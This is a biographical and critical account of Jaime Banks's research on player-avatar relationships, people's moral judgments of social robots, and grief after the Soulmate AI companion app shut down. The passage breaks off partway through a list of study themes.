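# Jaime Banks: a career in research on avatars, social robots and AI companions

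## Education and research on players and their avatars, to 2017

Jaime Banks is an American communication scholar at Syracuse University's School of Information Studies who studies how people come to treat machines as someone. She first studied video game players and the characters they control, then social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. Since 2022 she has worked on AI companions, conversational programs with which people have ongoing social or emotional relationships.

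Her field is human-machine communication, the study of how people and machines make meaning together. A researcher in this field might ask what the owner of a voice assistant takes the device to be, and why he thanks it. Much of this research depends on the idea of mind perception, in which a person attributes mental capacities to another entity, whether or not the entity has them. Researchers usually measure perceived mind on two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. People may see a chess computer as having plenty of agency and no experience, and a newborn baby as nearly the reverse.

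Moral agency is the capacity to consider right and wrong and to act on it. Moral patiency is the status of being an object of moral concern, one who can be wronged or benefited. Most adults have both, while a baby is only a moral patient. People can attribute either to a machine, but the attribution is evidence only of how they perceive it. If nine in ten respondents called a robot cruel, we would know how they perceive the robot but not whether it can be cruel. Banks's results, from the earliest on, are measurements of how people perceive machines.

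### From marketing to online games

Banks earned a bachelor's degree in mass communication from Mesa State College in Grand Junction, Colorado, in 2002, and a master's in technical communication from Colorado State University in 2004. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (Banks, 2016) lists three marketing jobs in Colorado between 2005 and 2010, at a Denver jeweler, a technology consultancy and a company that ran computer systems for financial firms. By 2009 she was also teaching at Colorado State again. She completed a PhD there in 2013 under Rosa Mikeal Martey, who studies identity in online worlds. She then spent a year as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto before moving to West Virginia University at the same rank in July 2014.

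As a doctoral student, Banks worked on two projects funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The first was SCRIBE, which stands for Social and Cultural Research in Bounded Environments, according to Colorado State University's *Understanding identity in online worlds*. It had a budget of $2 million, of which $432,000 went to Colorado State, and was part of an IARPA program called Reynard. According to IARPA, contractors in the program had to find behavior in virtual worlds that reveals facts about the player, such as gender, approximate age, education, occupation or ideology. Banks was senior research assistant from May 2010 to December 2012. She led play sessions, observed and interviewed players, managed five other assistants and trained the people who coded the data.

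Martey described some differences between younger and older players in *Gamers know grammar and aren't afraid to use it* (2014). In World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game with a shared, continuing world, younger players jumped about twice as much as older ones and moved backwards 30 percent more. In Second Life, a virtual world for socializing, older players used about half as many emoticons as younger ones and chose more stereotypically attractive avatars.

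The other project, CYCLES, was much larger, with $8.7 million in total funding, including $2.1 million for Colorado State. Its researchers built and tested a video game to train adults to notice and reduce their own cognitive biases. IARPA named six of these, including confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes) and anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information). In the University at Albany's *Video Game Aims to Train Adults to Overcome Critical Decision-Making Biases*, Tomek Strzalkowski, one of the investigators, gave the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons programs as an example of what the game should help people avoid. Banks had a smaller role in this project. From March 2011 to May 2013 she tested the game, scheduled participants and helped with coding schemes and reports. One version, CYCLES Carnivale, won a Serious Play award, according to Syracuse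 University's *Stromer-Galley's Bias Retraining Game Wins Serious Play Honors* (2015).

Jennifer Stromer-Galley was an investigator on both projects, along with Martey and Strzalkowski. By 2022 Syracuse University listed Stromer-Galley as senior associate dean of its School of Information Studies.

### Object, Me, Symbiote, Other

Programs like Reynard treat an avatar (the character through which a player acts in a game) as a clue to who the player is. In her doctoral research, Banks instead asked what the avatar is to the player.

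For *Human-Technology Relationality and Self-Network Organization*, Banks (2013) interviewed 29 World of Warcraft players. She recruited through game forums, Facebook and personal contacts. Of the 404 people who answered her survey, 335 volunteered for interviews. She chose 30 who varied in age, gender, style of play and strength of feeling about their avatars, but lost one of them to a faulty recording. She spoke with each player twice, once over Skype and once while they played together. For some of the joint sessions, she changed her avatar from its familiar Blood Elf body to an Undead one, because many players consider Blood Elves silly. The conversations produced about 70 hours of audio and 1,500 pages of transcript, which she coded for recurring themes.

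How close players felt to their avatars was related to whom they saw as in charge of the play. Banks distinguished moral agency, which here meant making decisions and answering for them, from functional agency, the ability to carry them out. Players tended to assign one to themselves and the other to the avatar. Those who used the avatar as a tool made the decisions and had it carry them out. Others said that the avatar decided and they just pushed the buttons. A player whom Banks calls Heiko was curious about a notorious torture quest but left it undone because his avatar would not do such a thing. Another, Chris, called his avatar "nothing but an extension of my arm into that universe."

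Banks identified four types of relationship from these patterns and from the players' main reasons for playing. In a hypothetical example, a player named Maya has a dwarf priest avatar called Orla, and Orla too can earn a good reward by torturing a prisoner.

If Orla is an Object to Maya, Maya weighs the quest's costs and benefits. She plays to compete, feels little for Orla, and switches characters if another would heal the group faster. If Orla is Me, Maya logs in most evenings to see her friends, says "I died" when Orla dies, and dislikes the quest for the same reasons she would dislike it anywhere. She doesn't see Orla as a separate person to be fond of, though she may be attached to her as she would be to an old coat. In a Symbiote relationship, Maya, who is shy, has made Orla outspoken. She practices leading groups as Orla and eventually starts speaking up at work. She might try the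 quest to see what sort of person it makes her. If Orla is an Other, she has a past and principles of her own. Maya would like the reward, but she lets the quest go because Orla would refuse it. Players with this last type of relationship tended to feel deep affection for their avatars and to play as an escape from everyday life.

The game's servers run the same program in all four cases. Banks reported that players never considered the avatar completely autonomous, and she thought some chose to play as though they lacked control because it was fun. The typology classifies the ways players regard their avatars. A player might move between these over time, a possibility she left to later research.

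The twenty-nine interviews show that people do talk about avatars in these ways. They can't be used to estimate how common each way is, since Banks chose the players for variety, and people who volunteer to discuss a game character for several hours presumably care about the game more than most. Banks began the interviews by asking players to talk about the avatar by name and to tell "his" or "her" story, which already implied that the avatar was a person. She acknowledged that she had helped to shape the accounts, though it is hard to say by how much.

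Two years later, she published the typology as a journal article, *Object, me, symbiote, other* (Banks, 2015). She contrasted it with the usual view of the bond as parasocial, or one-sided, like a viewer's attachment to a television personality who does not respond. She examined whether the relationship can be fully social, with player and avatar both materially contributing to it. One player in the dissertation wanted to high-five his teammates, but his avatar could not do it, so he made do with a bow and an unneeded healing spell. The avatar contributed by limiting what he could do, but a piano constrains a pianist too, so this kind of contribution cannot be what makes a relationship social. The dissertation emphasizes the player's experience of the avatar as a separate agent, which is again a perception.

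Banks also studied how these relationships contribute to a player's sense of self, using a method she devised and called object-relation mapping. The method draws on actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats people, things and ideas alike as points in a web of relations. If a player said he had an avatar called Dingle and deleted it, Banks would break the statement into pairs: player and avatar, avatar and name, player and deletion, avatar and deletion. Software then draws all the pairs from a player's interviews as one network, and an algorithm identifies clusters of closely connected points. Banks interpreted some of the clusters as personas, such as being a gamer, and the self as a network of personas. Players in different types of relationship drew on different personas and differed in how consistent their sense of self was between the game and the rest of life. The maps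 are less objective than they look, because Banks decided what counted as a pair and which algorithm to use, and she wrote that no single choice was correct.

### Measuring the relationship with Bowman

Her main co-author from this time on was Nicholas David Bowman, a video game researcher at West Virginia University, whom she thanked in her dissertation for help in its final stages. Bowman had approached the subject from the opposite direction, proposing with two colleagues in 2008 that players form a "character attachment," in which the player's mind and the character's merge to some degree. This attachment has four components: identification with the character, suspension of disbelief about its world, a sense of control over it and a sense of responsibility for it.

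The two approaches seem incompatible, since a player can hardly merge with a character and also have a relationship with it as another being. For their first joint paper, *Close intimate playthings?* (2013), Banks and Bowman returned to the dissertation interviews to look for the four components. Responsibility and suspension of disbelief rose from Object to Other, while control fell. Identification was highest among the Me players, in the middle of the range. This is what one would expect if merging and closeness are separate, since a player must first see the avatar as another being to care for it that way.

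Banks and Bowman's next study, *Avatars are (sometimes) people too* (2016, first published online in 2014), was a quantitative analysis of the language in interviews with online game players. They found statistically robust associations between language patterns, the components of character attachment and the four types. According to Loyer's account of the study in *Parasocial and Social Player-Avatar Relationships* (2015), players with an Object relationship tended to leave out pronouns when they talked about the avatar, while those with an Other relationship used "he" and "she." This is suggestive but a fairly weak test of the typology, because pronouns were among the cues from which Banks had drawn the types, so some agreement was to be expected.

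In 2016, Banks and Bowman published a questionnaire called PAX, for player-avatar interaction. *PAX Scale Development* describes how they built it. They asked 494 players of massively multiplayer online games (the genre of World of Warcraft) 95 questions about how social the player-avatar relationship is. They kept the 16 questions whose answers were most consistent with one another and added 17 from the character attachment scale. A principal components analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, left 18 questions in four groups. They dropped three more after surveying a second sample of more than 440 World of Warcraft players.

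The four dimensions in their article's title are emotion, anthropomorphism, realism and control. Emotional investment covers statements such as "I love this avatar." Anthropomorphic autonomy covers the idea that the avatar has thoughts, feelings and a life of its own. Suspension of disbelief, the scale's label for realism, covers attention to errors and contradictions in the avatar's world. Sense of control covers whether the avatar does what the player wants. Players answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and said which of the four types described them. In the table of mean scores below, the first figure is for the general sample and the second is for the World of Warcraft players.

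| Dimension | Object | Me | Symbiote | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional investment | 4.07 / 4.62 | 5.62 / 5.81 | 5.96 / 6.09 | 5.50 / 5.75 |
| Anthropomorphic autonomy | 1.29 / 1.49 | 1.78 / 2.60 | 3.31 / 3.55 | 3.45 / 3.48 |
| Suspension of disbelief | 3.57 / 2.88 | 4.47 / 3.87 | 4.86 / 4.31 | 4.50 / 4.42 |
| Sense of control | 6.51 / 6.12 | 6.48 / 6.24 | 5.80 / 6.08 | 5.78 / 6.12 |

The results broadly match the interviews. Object players cared least about their avatars and were least inclined to see them as having minds, while Symbiote and Other players were most inclined to. But the steady rise in closeness from Object to Other did not appear. Me, Symbiote and Other players were about equally invested emotionally, with no statistically significant difference among them, so only Object players differed on that dimension. None of the four dimensions distinguished Symbiote from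 Other players in either sample. Symbiote and Other players had a lower sense of control in the general sample, but not among the World of Warcraft players. These results arguably support three types about as well as four.

Even players who called their avatar an Other averaged about 3.5 on anthropomorphic autonomy, the measure of whether the avatar has its own thoughts and feelings. That is on the disagreeing side of the midpoint, and they rated their own control at around 6 out of 7. So people can treat a character as a social partner, and feel a good deal for it, without quite believing that it has thoughts and feelings of its own.

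Banks and Bowman also checked the scale against other measures. Players with high emotional investment and high anthropomorphic autonomy reported a more human-like relationship with the avatar, and sense of control made no difference, as they had predicted. Together the four dimensions accounted for 31 percent of the variation in human-like relatedness beyond that explained by age, gender and hours of play. They accounted for less of the variation in people's motives for playing, with 16 to 19 percent for the wish to immerse oneself in the game world and, for social motives, 7 percent in one sample and 1 percent in the other.

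The four-part model fitted both samples closely, but Banks and Bowman had used the same samples to choose the questions, which makes the fit look better than it is. All the players also came from one genre. In *The duo is in the details*, Bowman, Banks and Downs (2016) suggested that first-person shooters, in which the player sees through the character's eyes, may prompt more identification than games in that genre do.

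Realism is the oddest dimension of the scale, since repeatedly checking a story for contradictions does not sound like suspending disbelief. Banks, Bowman and colleagues (2019), in *The common player-avatar interaction scale (cPAX)*, renamed it "critical concern" when they revised the questionnaire for use in English, German and traditional Chinese. Only the anthropomorphic autonomy dimension stayed the same. Banks and colleagues conceded that the original measure had theoretical gaps and limited reliability in some dimensions. Nobody outside the team had yet evaluated the new version, which *What is Critical Concern?* later set out to do.

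In 2010, Banks won the Jung-Sook Lee Award, the top-paper prize of the communication and technology division at the Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication, for a paper on how people interpret screen names. The National Communication Association named her network model of the self a top paper in 2014, and the Eastern Communication Association did the same in 2016 for her study with Martey of how players cope when an expansion remakes their game. Two books she edited with Robert Mejia and Aubrie Adams, *The 100 Greatest Video Game Characters* and *The 100 Greatest Video Game Franchises*, were in press in early 2016. In 2015 she became founding chair of the National Communication Association's Game Studies Division, a post that Bowman held by 2019, according to Texas Tech University.

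Her interests were already extending beyond game characters. In September 2015 she applied unsuccessfully to Microsoft, with Bowman and Elizabeth Cohen, for money to study how people respond to holographic social agents. In April 2016 she and Bowman gave a talk on social relations with non-humans, "from teddy bears and pets to avatars and robots." Years later, when robots had long been a main subject of her work, Banks, Harper and Bowman used the avatar scale as the model for a measure of how people relate to robots that they operate remotely, presented in *Initial Validation of the Teleoperator-Avatar Robot Interaction Scale (TARX)*.

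## Moral judgments of robots at West Virginia and Texas Tech, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 Banks went to a robotics conference where the makers of Valkyrie, NASA's humanoid robot, were showing how it uses its sensors to find its way around. Her face flashed across the robot's visual field. "I saw that robot see me and that blew my mind," she recalls in Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship*. She felt that the robot was someone, and she wondered whether other people also saw minds in machines. The story is a little too neat as an account of how she came to robots, since she was already looking beyond game characters by 2015. But it is a good example of mind perception, because she felt seen when a sensor picked up her face.

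Her research on games led her to wonder how people would divide responsibility with machines they cannot fully control. In WVU Today's *Jamie Banks* (2018), a West Virginia University news item that misspells her name, she explained that players do a lot in games that they might think immoral, and that some avoid feeling responsible by saying "My avatar did that." A player who says this can't be entirely serious, because he controls the avatar, but someone working beside a robot that chooses its own movements could reasonably blame the robot.

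### The MARIA project and the move to Texas

The question grew into the MARIA project, short for Moral Agency in Robot-human InterActions and named after a character in Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis* who appears as both human and machine. In October 2018 West Virginia University announced that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds basic research for the US Air Force, was supporting the project with $730,000. Banks planned 11 studies, combining surveys, experiments and observations of people with a full-size humanoid robot. The money came from a program that aims at "properly calibrated trust" between people and the machines on their teams, which presumably means trusting a machine about as much as it deserves. Banks studied how much people trust a robot and why, but her designs don't measure how much trust the robot deserves.

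WVU Today called the grant a three-year award, while Texas Tech University called it a 3.5-year one in 2019. Neither gave start and end dates, so the difference could reflect an extension or just rounding. Banks credited the same award number, FA9550-19-1-0006, in a 2024 paper, but that doesn't show how long the grant lasted, because papers often come out long after their funding ends.

In 2019 she moved to Texas Tech's College of Media and Communication as associate professor of advertising and brand strategy. Bowman, her co-author on the avatar research, joined the journalism department the same year. By December, according to the radio station KTTZ (2019), she had people judging the morality and trustworthiness of Ray (spelled "Rae" by the station), a robot she had bought with the grant. Ray is a Robothespian, a human-sized robot from the British company Engineered Arts, with white body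 shells, a projected female face and a synthetic American voice. Banks told KTTZ that researchers already know a good bit about how humans behave with other humans, and she wanted to know whether they should apply that knowledge to machines or expect something different.

### Good and bad behavior

Banks first needed a way to measure how far people regard a machine as a moral agent, so in 2019 she published a ten-item questionnaire, the perceived moral agency scale. By her definition, which the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024) reproduces, the score does not depend on whether the machine "actually has agency or morality." Six items cover morality, such as the capacity to tell right from wrong. The other four cover dependency, or reliance on programming and human control, and count against agency. It makes sense to score the two separately, because someone might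 think that a robot knows right from wrong but still does only what its programmers tell it to.

The database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, rates scales by how carefully their makers developed them. This scale passed 11 of 13 checks, for a rating of 85 percent. It failed the check on the number of respondents per question at the outset, and its statistics for individual questions were incomplete.

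Banks used the scale in two experiments on good and bad behavior, first published online in 2020. They draw on Moral Foundations Theory, the theory that people judge right and wrong through several distinct kinds of quick intuition. The usual foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with liberty as a proposed sixth. An act can uphold or violate a foundation; for example, harm violates care and betrayal violates loyalty.

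The first experiment was an online survey of 402 people, roughly representative of the US in age, sex and political ideology. Each watched videos of either the robot or a young woman, both named Ray, responding to seven dilemmas. Six matched the moral foundations, and one involved a non-moral norm. The robot and the woman spoke from the same script, and Ray either upheld every norm or violated every one. After each video, participants rated how good the behavior was and how responsible Ray was for it. At the end, they rated Ray's mind, morality and trustworthiness.

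In the second experiment, 92 residents of a southwestern US city came to a laboratory and read the dilemmas aloud to Ray in person. A hidden operator triggered the robot's lines. The robot was too large to move between sessions, so Banks could not randomly assign people to the robot or the woman. The first 58 participants met the robot and the other 34 met the woman.

People in the online experiment rated violations as worse than good conduct on every foundation, and it made almost no difference whether Ray was a robot or a human. The laboratory results were similar, except that the loyalty dilemma produced no effect. In person, people also held both the robot and the human Ray more responsible for bad behavior than for good. The one notable difference between robot and human concerned fairness. On a seven-point scale of goodness, the robot averaged 6.33 for behaving fairly and 2.14 for behaving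 unfairly, while the woman averaged 4.94 and 4.38. Banks pointed out that this dilemma touched on people losing their jobs, a familiar worry about robots.

Banks has since summed up her findings by saying that "bad behavior is bad behavior," whoever does it, but that machines carry a heavier burden to behave well, "getting less credit when they do and more blame when they don't." The experiments support the first claim quite well, but their support for the second is much weaker. On fairness, where judgments of the robot and the woman did differ, the robot got more blame for behaving badly but also more credit for behaving well.

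The idea that robots get less credit seems to come from a different analysis, in which Banks looked at which ratings went together. When people met the woman, their ratings of her responsibility were related to how moral and trustworthy they found her. With the robot, responsibility was mostly unrelated to the other ratings, or else people trusted it more when they thought it had behaved well and was not very responsible for doing so. Banks took this to mean that a robot has to be good without getting credit for it. That is a reasonable reading, but the way ratings relate to each other doesn't show that people give robots less credit than they give humans. The laboratory version of the analysis also modeled 20 ratings using only 34 people who met the woman and 58 who met the robot, and accounted for 99.9 and 97.4 percent of the shared variance, respectively. Such a close fit in such small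 samples usually means that the model is fitting noise.

Other researchers' findings on blame differ. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, found that people blame artificial agents less than humans on every foundation, the opposite of Banks's summary. In Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?*, people blamed humans and machines equally for breaking a norm. When both were involved, more blame for one meant less for the other, so people do seem to offload responsibility, as Banks had wondered. The experiments in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* fit her summary better, since people were less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially when someone got hurt. The kind of case may explain some of the disagreement, since giving a considered answer to a dilemma, as Ray did,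 is different from causing an accident.

There is more agreement that people attribute partial moral agency to machines, which is the overall pattern across the 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*.

### Robots on the receiving end

People see a robot as a moral agent if they can blame it. Researchers had studied less whether people also see robots as moral patients, which someone can wrong. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) distinguishes whether a robot has the properties that would make it a moral patient, whether people ought to treat it as one, and whether they perceive it as one. She studies only perception and says that taking a position on the first two questions is beyond the scope of her work.

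Banks cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who has argued that granting robots any moral status is itself immoral because they would then compete with humans for resources and standing. In this form, the objection concerns harm to people and does not depend on whether robots can feel, though it would be much harder to accept if they could.

For the study, 442 US residents, roughly representative in sex, race, age and political ideology, each watched a video of one of three robots: a spider-like machine with six legs, a stationary one with a single eye, or the Robothespian. All three robots were called Ray and gave the same introduction in the same voice. Participants then wrote stories of three to five sentences about a human treating Ray in a particular way, for example with loyalty or betrayal. There were 12 prompts, one for upholding and one for violating each of the six foundations.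 Each participant got prompts for three foundations, either upheld or violated.

Banks coded the stories for what the humans in them did to Ray, and found three main themes for each prompt.

| Foundation | When people uphold it | When people violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Engage, affirm, guard | Attack physically, attack verbally, objectify |
| Fairness | Humanize, elevate, redress | Separate, compromise, delete |
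| Loyalty | Bond, protect, serve | Exploit, deceive, discard |
| Authority | Acquiesce, venerate, petition | Resist, invalidate, reject |
| Purity | Preserve, manage, curate | Injure, corrupt, manipulate |
| Liberty | Cultivate, cede, construct | Restrict, diminish, force |

Many of the stories would also work with a human victim. In one, Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four, and the hostess asks if they mean three. In another, Ray is charging at a free outlet when a man tells her to beat it and plugs in his phone. Other stories depend on Ray being a machine. One example of unfairness is treating her in a way that voids her warranty, and one loyal friend gives her a squirt of oil as he would give a dog a treat. People who wanted to keep Ray pure restricted her to the Hallmark Channel, and some thought loyalty might mean taking the robots' side in an uprising.

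Banks concluded that seeing a robot as a moral patient depends largely on how people treat the boundary between humans and machines. In the stories of good treatment, humans tend to play the boundary down by inviting Ray in, asking how she is or defending her rights. In the stories of bad treatment, they insist on it and treat Ray as a tool, a piece of property or "just a robot." The pattern is clearest for care, fairness and loyalty. It is less clear for the other three foundations, where even good treatment could be self-interested, as when people respected Ray's authority because she was useful to them.

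The prompts may have produced some of this pattern. The fairness prompt asked for a story in which the human "treats Ray equally" or lets Ray have rights equal to those of others, so it isn't surprising that people wrote about treating Ray like a human. The care and harm prompts were worded as if Ray had a physical, mental or emotional well-being. Banks also left out responses that rejected the premise entirely. The study therefore shows how people imagine wronging a robot when asked to, but not how many think a robot can be wronged. Banks coded the stories alone and acknowledged that another researcher might have read them differently.

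Banks analyzed the three robots together and did not compare them. In *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots* (2024), Estrella, with Banks as mentor, compared the language people used about each robot in the same stories. The original article opens *Should Robots Have Standing?* (2022), a collection edited by the philosophers Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. The collection also includes arguments about the questions that Banks had set aside.

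In 2023 Banks and Bowman published a questionnaire on patiency, with three statements for each of the six foundations. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) lists all 18 statements and gives the scale a score of 92 percent. Every statement says what "this robot should" have or receive, so respondents have to judge how a robot ought to be treated, a question the researchers don't answer themselves. Some of the statements also seem to cover more than patiency. For example, one says the robot should be admired for its skills, and a person could agree with that about a chess computer without thinking that anyone could wrong it.

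### Koban and the question of mind

Banks worked on several of the studies with Ray together with Kevin Koban, a communication researcher at the University of Vienna. Koban was the lead author of *It feels, therefore it is* (2023), which reanalyzed data from six studies with 967 participants in total. Koban and Banks distinguish mind perception, or rating particular capacities such as whether Ray can feel happy, from mind ascription, or deciding outright whether Ray has a mind. A person might rate several capacities highly and still say Ray has no mind, because they believe a manufactured thing cannot have one.

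In two of the six studies, people watched or took part in standard tests of how people infer others' mental states. In another, they socialized, worked or played with the robot, Ray, and in the other three they judged its moral, immoral or ambiguous behavior. All the participants rated Ray from 1 to 7 on 20 capacities and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. The capacities form three groups: reality interaction (such as perceiving and moving), affective capacity (feelings) and social-moral capacity (such as telling right from wrong).

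In five of the studies, between 38 and 56 percent of people said that Ray had a mind. The published table gives 70 percent for the sixth, but that study's regression implies about 30, so the table's two columns are probably swapped. Yet the average rating for feelings was below the midpoint in every study, ranging from 2.55 to 3.73. Players who called their avatar an Other had similarly doubted that it had thoughts and feelings of its own.

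Feelings nevertheless best distinguished the people who said yes from those who said no. Each additional point on affective capacity multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, which would raise an even chance of saying yes to about 64 percent. The figure was 1.40 for reality interaction and 1.08 for social-moral capacity, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The link with feelings was much the same whether people met Ray or watched a video, though it was not statistically significant in one small study of 76 students.

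The paper's title suggests that people infer a mind from perceived feelings. In the text, Koban and Banks note that the reverse could equally be true, since people might decide at once that Ray has a mind and then give Ray higher ratings for feelings to justify that decision. Participants answered both sets of questions after the encounter, so the data can't show which judgment came first.

Koban and Banks also go further philosophically in this paper than Banks had in 2021. They argue that because nobody can directly observe another's inner states, we have to classify robots based on people's evaluations, and that whether something counts as a being is "a matter of psychological and social construction." This doesn't follow. If we can't check whether a robot has a mind, we may have to rely on judgments about it, but those judgments could still be wrong. For example, a hidden person was choosing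 Ray's responses, so participants who credited her with a mind because of them were reacting partly to that person's mind.

### Do mind, morality and trust go together?

In her robot studies, Banks repeatedly found that people who rated a robot highly on one of these qualities also rated it highly on the others. Banks, Koban and Haggadone reported in 2022 that people who saw a robot on video as more of a moral agent also saw it as more of a moral patient. Research on humans suggests the opposite pattern. According to the theory of moral typecasting, the more we see someone as a moral agent, the less we see them as a moral patient, so we don't see heroes as victims.

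In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024), Banks suggested that people meeting a robot for the first time use a mental shortcut, making one hasty judgment that covers its mind, moral agency, moral patiency and trustworthiness. A robot that displayed one of these would then get credit for the rest. A household robot that warned people it could break might therefore seem more trustworthy. Banks noted that the shortcut could help people accept robots, but that designing robots to trigger it could amount to exploiting people.

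She tested the idea in three studies. In the first, 422 people read a statement that affirmed or denied one of the four qualities, for example that the robot had no authentic intelligence, and then watched a video of Ray. The four ratings were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.17 and 0.51. They were higher when the statement affirmed a quality than when it denied one, and which quality it was made no significant difference.

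In the second study, 400 people saw either a magazine cover about ethical robots or a fashion cover with Kylie Jenner, then watched a video of the robot or a human. The robot cover raised the robot's combined score only from 2.83 to 2.99 out of 7. People who gave higher scores wanted less distance from Ray. The four judgments were slightly less tightly linked for the robot than for the human, although Banks had predicted the opposite.

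The third study repeated the second in person, with 42 students, but did not find the same pattern. None of the four ratings of the robot correlated significantly with any other, and Banks abandoned the planned analysis. Participants commented on the hiss of the robot's air-driven muscles and on its unsettling stare. Those who met the human found her awkward, probably because she was imitating the robot.

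It's hard to know how much weight to give this result. Two-thirds of the students were in information science, so they may have known more about robots than most people. The third study was also too small to rule out that the shortcut works in person. If about half of the 42 students met the robot, a correlation would have had to reach roughly 0.43 to be significant, so a link as weak as some of those in the first study would almost certainly have gone undetected.

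Banks also considered the explanation that people respond to a robot on video parasocially, as they would to a television character, and respond differently to one in the room. She suggested that researchers might do better to study only live encounters. That explanation would weaken much of her own evidence, including the 442 sets of stories about Ray, which all came from people who had only seen a robot on a screen.

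## The move to Syracuse and the first studies of AI companions, 2022 to 2025

Banks joined Syracuse University's School of Information Studies in fall 2022, after three years at Texas Tech. By then she had published more than 60 peer-reviewed articles. She told Syracuse University that she was glad to be at a school focused on "the intersection of technology and society," and she saw links between her work on machine agents and her new colleagues' research on smart cities, the future of work and machine learning. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, from the IARPA projects, was among those who welcomed her.

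### The LinkLab

At Syracuse, Banks works with Ray, the robot from her moral judgment studies, in a laboratory called the LinkLab. Graduate and undergraduate students help her collect and analyze data there. One undergraduate, Rio Harper, built a robotic arm with a 3D printer and wrote its code from scratch. Banks also mentors Dio Brown, a student exploring whether AI can develop understanding by learning the way a child does, according to the Syracuse University iSchool. Brown is studying what a machine can do, which Banks's own studies don't address. In her graduate course, Dynamics of Human AI Interaction, Banks uses futurist fiction to get students to think about situations that don't exist yet.

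Harper also joined Banks and Bowman in extending the avatar research to teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. Their 2025 conference paper, *Subjective experiences of robot teleoperation*, presented a framework called TARX. A robot operator is in much the same position as a World of Warcraft player, because both act through a body that isn't their own and rely on it to carry out their decisions. It makes sense to ask operators what Banks and Bowman had asked players, such as whether the robot does what they want and whether they care about it.

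The comparison has limits, because a robot can drop a real glass or hurt someone. An operator who blames the robot might also be right if its grip slipped or the signal arrived late.

### Professorship and rank

In April 2024 the school named Banks its Katchmar-Wilhelm Endowed Professor. The three-year post is meant to help an associate professor reach her career goals, build her reputation and the school's, and eventually become a full professor, according to Syracuse University's *iSchool Professor Awarded Katchmar Wilhelm Professorship* (2024). The school set up the professorship in 2016 with part of a bequest from Estelle Wilhelm, a graduate who became a librarian.

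Banks told the Syracuse University iSchool that she would use the three years to study people's interactions with AI companions, including the risks and benefits. She also planned to study the cognitive biases that lead people to trust or fear robots, and how popular media affect people's understanding of AI.

Syracuse pages have called Banks both "associate professor" and "professor," mainly because her rank changed. She was still an associate professor in January 2025, when Cox (2025) profiled her in *Syracuse Professor Jaime Banks on the rise of AI companionship*. The university's 2026 catalogue, *School of Information Studies*, lists her as "Professor, Katchmar-Wilhelm Professor" and many of her colleagues as associate professors. The catalogue also names Jeffrey Rubin as interim dean, a job he took up on May 11, 2026, according to *Jeffrey Rubin to Serve as Interim Dean* (Loughlin, 2026).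 As of December 2026, Banks is a full professor, and her term in the named professorship should run into 2027.

Banks directed the school's PhD program in 2024 and early 2025, but the 2026 catalogue lists Ingrid Erickson in that role. In January 2026 Banks won election to a two-year term on a university committee that advises the provost on difficult promotion and tenure cases (Loughlin, 2026, *Provost's Advisory Committee on Promotion and Tenure Adds 6*).

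### When Soulmate closed

Companion apps use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Banks points out that the apps also have some memory of past conversations, which lets a relationship continue. The relationship still depends on a company keeping its servers running. In September 2023 the app Soulmate shut down, and thousands of people lost their companions, according to the Syracuse University iSchool.

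Banks surveyed 58 users in the days before and after the shutdown, asking open-ended questions about the loss, what they had decided to do about it and how they were coping. Banks published the results in 2024 as *Deletion, Departure, Death*, in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*.

A few users were only disappointed, but others were deeply distraught. Most described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. Some said they had lost a close friend or the love of their life. Others described losing a whole social world. One user, whose family with the companion included a dog, wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created."

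Users often worked out with their companions what to do about the shutdown. Most coped by capturing the companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform. This is hard to reconcile with the talk of death, since people don't expect to bring back a dead friend by recreating her personality elsewhere. Perhaps, like the players who called their avatar an Other, these users treated the companion as a social partner without quite believing that it was one. Or they may have fully believed it was one and tried whatever they could to preserve it.

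People also sought support from one another in online forums. Banks worries about people whose loss others don't recognize as legitimate. They "may be going through deep grief with no support," she told the school. She also concluded that designers should plan for such losses. Both points apply whether or not the companion had a mind, because the user's grief is real.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a later paper on the design problem, argues that ending an AI relationship is often necessary and isn't harmful in itself, but becomes traumatic when a company cuts the connection without helping users through it. A companion can also seem to die while the app keeps running. When Replika, another companion app, removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, users described their companions as "lobotomized."

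Banks's survey is good evidence that some people grieve for an AI companion, and it shows how they talk about that grief. It can't be used to estimate how common the grief is, because respondents chose to take part, and users who were untroubled and switched to another app had little reason to do so. If Soulmate had 5,000 users and only 100 of them grieved, the survey could have produced much the same results.

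It is also hard to tell from the survey whether the relationships had been good for people. Banks's statement that users "found great fulfillment and gratification" in them relies on users' own accounts, and people tend to speak well of what they have just lost. The survey also has no data on them from before they met their companions.

### On the same page

Banks and Qingyu Liang of the City University of Macau also studied people's feeling that an AI understands them, which matters both in companionship and in ordinary work with AI. In *On the Same Page*, Liang and Banks (2025) call this perceived shared understanding. People have it when they think that they and the AI know the same things about a situation and interpret them the same way. They could be wrong about what the AI understands, or about whether it understands anything.

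They asked 162 people, most of them students, to paste part of a real conversation with ChatGPT into a survey. Some had to choose a successful conversation and others an unsuccessful one. Everyone then explained how their understanding of the situation seemed similar to the AI's and how it seemed different.

Liang sorted the answers into themes, and Banks challenged the sorting. Five of the eight final themes came up in answers to both questions:

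- whether the AI grasped the user's words and intentions
- whether it shared the user's goals and approach
- whether the conversation flowed
- whether the user was satisfied with the result
- whether the AI took account of the context

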